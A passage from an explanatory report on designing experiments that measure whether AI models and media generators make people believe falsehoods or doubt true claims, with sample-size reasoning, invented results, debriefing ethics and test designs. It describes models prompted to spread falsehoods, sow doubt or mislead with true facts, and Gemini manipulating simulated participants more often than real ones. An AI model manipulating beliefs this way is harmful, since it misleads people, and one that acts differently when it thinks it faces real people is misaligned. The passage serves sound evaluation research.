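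If a fifth of participants don't return after four weeks, the researchers must start with 875 per group, or 3,500 in all. If they compare three groups with the no-contact group and want to keep the risk of any false alarm at 5 percent, a strict correction raises the requirement to about 930 per group, before allowing for dropouts. They need fewer people if they use each person's first answer to predict the later one. With a correlation of 0.6 between the two answers, the basic requirement of 697 per group falls to 697 × (1 − 0.6²), or about 450.

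### Reading a set of results

The following results are invented. Each group has 700 people, and average belief in the target claim started at 85 percent in every group. The figures come from the session in which people talked to the model, except in the last row.

| | No contact | Accurate information | Falsehood | Doubt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Belief in the target claim | 82% | 86% | 62% | 64% |
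| Put the target claim below 50% | 4% | 3% | 30% | 9% |
| "I don't know" about the target claim | 8% | 6% | 12% | 31% |
| Entropy, target claim (bits) | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| Brier score, target claim | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| Belief in related true claims | 75% | 76% | 72% | 66% |
| Belief in unrelated true claims | 74% | 74% | 73% | 71% |
| Belief in false claims | 30% | 29% | 31% | 27% |
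| Trust in the newspaper (1 to 7) | 4.6 | 4.7 | 4.3 | 4.2 |
| Opened the investigators' findings | 20% | 24% | 22% | 12% |
| Belief in the target claim, four weeks later | 81% | 84% | 80% | 75% |

Belief fell from 85 to 82 percent even among people who talked to no model, so the evaluator should compare the other groups with 82 percent. By that comparison, the model that argued for the falsehood lowered average belief by 20 points, and the model that created doubt lowered it by 18. But a score that counted only people who crossed 50 percent would rate the first model about five times as effective (26 extra people in 100, compared with five). Most of the harm in the doubt group appears in entropy and in the "I don't know" answers, which rose by 23 points.

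The facts about forgery justified none of that doubt, since people who learned them became slightly more confident. If accurate information had also lowered belief, the evaluator would subtract that drop from the measured doubt.

The doubt also spread to unrelated true claims, with belief three points lower in the doubt group than in the no-contact group. If these ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, the difference is 0.15 standard deviations, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about −5 to −1 points. Belief in false claims was also three points lower. The gap in belief between true and false claims was 44 points in both groups, so people became more suspicious without getting better at telling true from false. The one-point changes in the falsehood group could be due to chance.

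The link helps distinguish scepticism from cynicism. In the doubt group, 12 percent opened the findings, compared with 20 percent of the no-contact group, which suggests that some people had given up on finding out. If the figure had risen to 30 percent, the same fall in belief would be less worrying, because people would at least have been looking for better evidence.

Ethical researchers would correct the misleading models' claims at the end of the session, so the figures in the last row, from four weeks later, measure the doubt that remained after the correction, not how long it would have lasted without one.

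### Ethics and debriefing

Deliberately making people doubt the truth could harm them. Akbulut and colleagues argue that causing real harm in an experiment isn't defensible, so they use low-stakes tasks. A test of doubt should likewise avoid vaccines, current elections and emergencies. Settled cases about people who have left public life are safer.

Costello and colleagues' procedure is a useful starting point. Their consent form warned that information in the study might be inaccurate. After a model had promoted a conspiracy theory, participants read a notice that the AI might have used fabricated information, and they confirmed that they understood it. They then talked to a second model, which had the full transcript and instructions to rebut each false claim. In the first experiment, this lowered belief in the theory by 19.2 points.

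Rebutting false claims may not be enough to undo doubt, because a model can mislead people with true statements. In the quarter of Costello and colleagues' conversations in which the claims were most accurate, belief in the conspiracy theory still rose by 5 to 12 points, depending on the experiment. If a model creates doubt by listing real forgeries, the debriefing has no false claims to correct, so it should explain how investigators authenticated the recording and why the other cases are different.

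The debriefing could also cause doubt, since people learn that a persuasive AI has just misled them. Before participants leave, researchers should ask again about a few unrelated true claims. They can also check that participants understood the debriefing, as Akbulut and colleagues did with a video, a written explanation and a compulsory quiz.

Researchers could measure how long doubt lasts by delaying the debriefing for four weeks, but participants would have a less accurate view of the world during that time, and some would never return to hear the correction. If an ethics board agrees, the delay might be acceptable for a trivial claim, such as whether an old advertisement is authentic, but it is hard to justify for a claim that could affect someone's vote or health.

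### Why simulated participants can't replace people

AI models that simulate participants seem to be least reliable in the middle of the scale, where uncertainty appears. This is a drawback to using them in place of 2,800 people, although doing so would be cheap and would avoid deceiving anyone. Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, asked 391 people in Britain for their views on three topics before and after reading Reddit comments. They then had six AI models each simulate every participant. The models generally chose neutral positions too often. They also changed their answers more often than people did, but by smaller amounts. Researchers who used simulated participants to test for doubt could mistake these errors for an effect of the model under evaluation.

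All six models also failed to predict people's initial views from their demographics and personality. They did better when the researchers supplied each person's real initial view, but collecting those views means recruiting people anyway. *Enhancing LLMs with Cognitive-Affective Personality Inference for Simulating Human Social-Psychological Behavior* (2026) reviews related work which found that simulated samples can vary less than real ones and give inaccurate effect sizes. Too little variation makes an effect look larger when it is measured in standard deviations.

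The persuading model can also behave differently with simulated participants. When Akbulut and colleagues told Gemini to manipulate people, their judge found manipulative tactics in 64.5 percent of Gemini's messages to simulated participants and 30.3 percent of its messages to real ones.

*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes a more defensible use of simulated participants, in which researchers correct simulated results with human data. For a simplified example, suppose belief falls by 10 points in a large simulated sample. In a smaller study with both simulated and human participants, it falls by nine points among the simulated participants and five among the humans. The simulation exaggerated the fall by four points, so the corrected estimate is six. This method works only under explicit assumptions, and testing a new AI model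 may require new human data because the simulation's errors could be different for that model.

Simulation can also help find badly worded questions before the experiment. Hazra, Clark and colleagues (2026), in *UNEXPECTEDPARROTS*, have AI models play 50 varied participants and examine how each interprets a draft question. One draft asked how often people had encountered AI-generated content. Some simulated participants answered "rarely" because they doubted that they could recognise it, so the question measured both exposure and the ability to spot fakes. Simulated answers can reveal such a problem even if they aren't realistic.

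### Testing image and video generators

Image and video generators produce media, not arguments, so testing them requires different groups. One group sees no clip. Another sees an authentic clip on the same topic as the target recording. A third sees a generated clip of something that never happened. The fourth sees a generated clip meant to cast doubt on the target recording, such as a near-copy in which the mayor refuses the bribe. People who see both versions might not believe the copy but might no longer know which to trust. Afterwards, everyone judges the target recording and the same other claims as before.

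The authentic and generated clips must be as alike as possible apart from their origin. *Sure Enough to Share?* (2026) shows one way to match them. The researchers made short clips with Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney, including a hurricane filmed shakily through a car windscreen. They then looked for human-made clips with similar subjects, actions and visual style, and trimmed them to a similar length, since most of the generated ones lasted 5 to 10 seconds. Sound was a problem because the Midjourney clips had none and in many others it didn't fit the picture. Muting every clip would make the comparison fairer, but the test would then understate what a generator with convincing sound can do.

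Evaluators should also decide in advance how many clips to generate and how to choose among them. A propagandist would pick the best of 50 attempts, while a test that uses the first attempt measures what a casual user would get. Reporting both results would show how much the harm depends on effort. For footage of people, evaluators can film actors who have agreed to appear in both the authentic and the generated versions, which avoids making a deepfake of a real mayor.

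Researchers can compare several generators using the same no-clip and authentic-clip groups if they run all the groups at the same time. Each extra generator then adds two groups of about 700 people. Each participant should be in only one group, because someone who has already judged one generator's fakes may be more suspicious of the next generator's. Researchers would then attribute to the second generator doubt that the first had caused.
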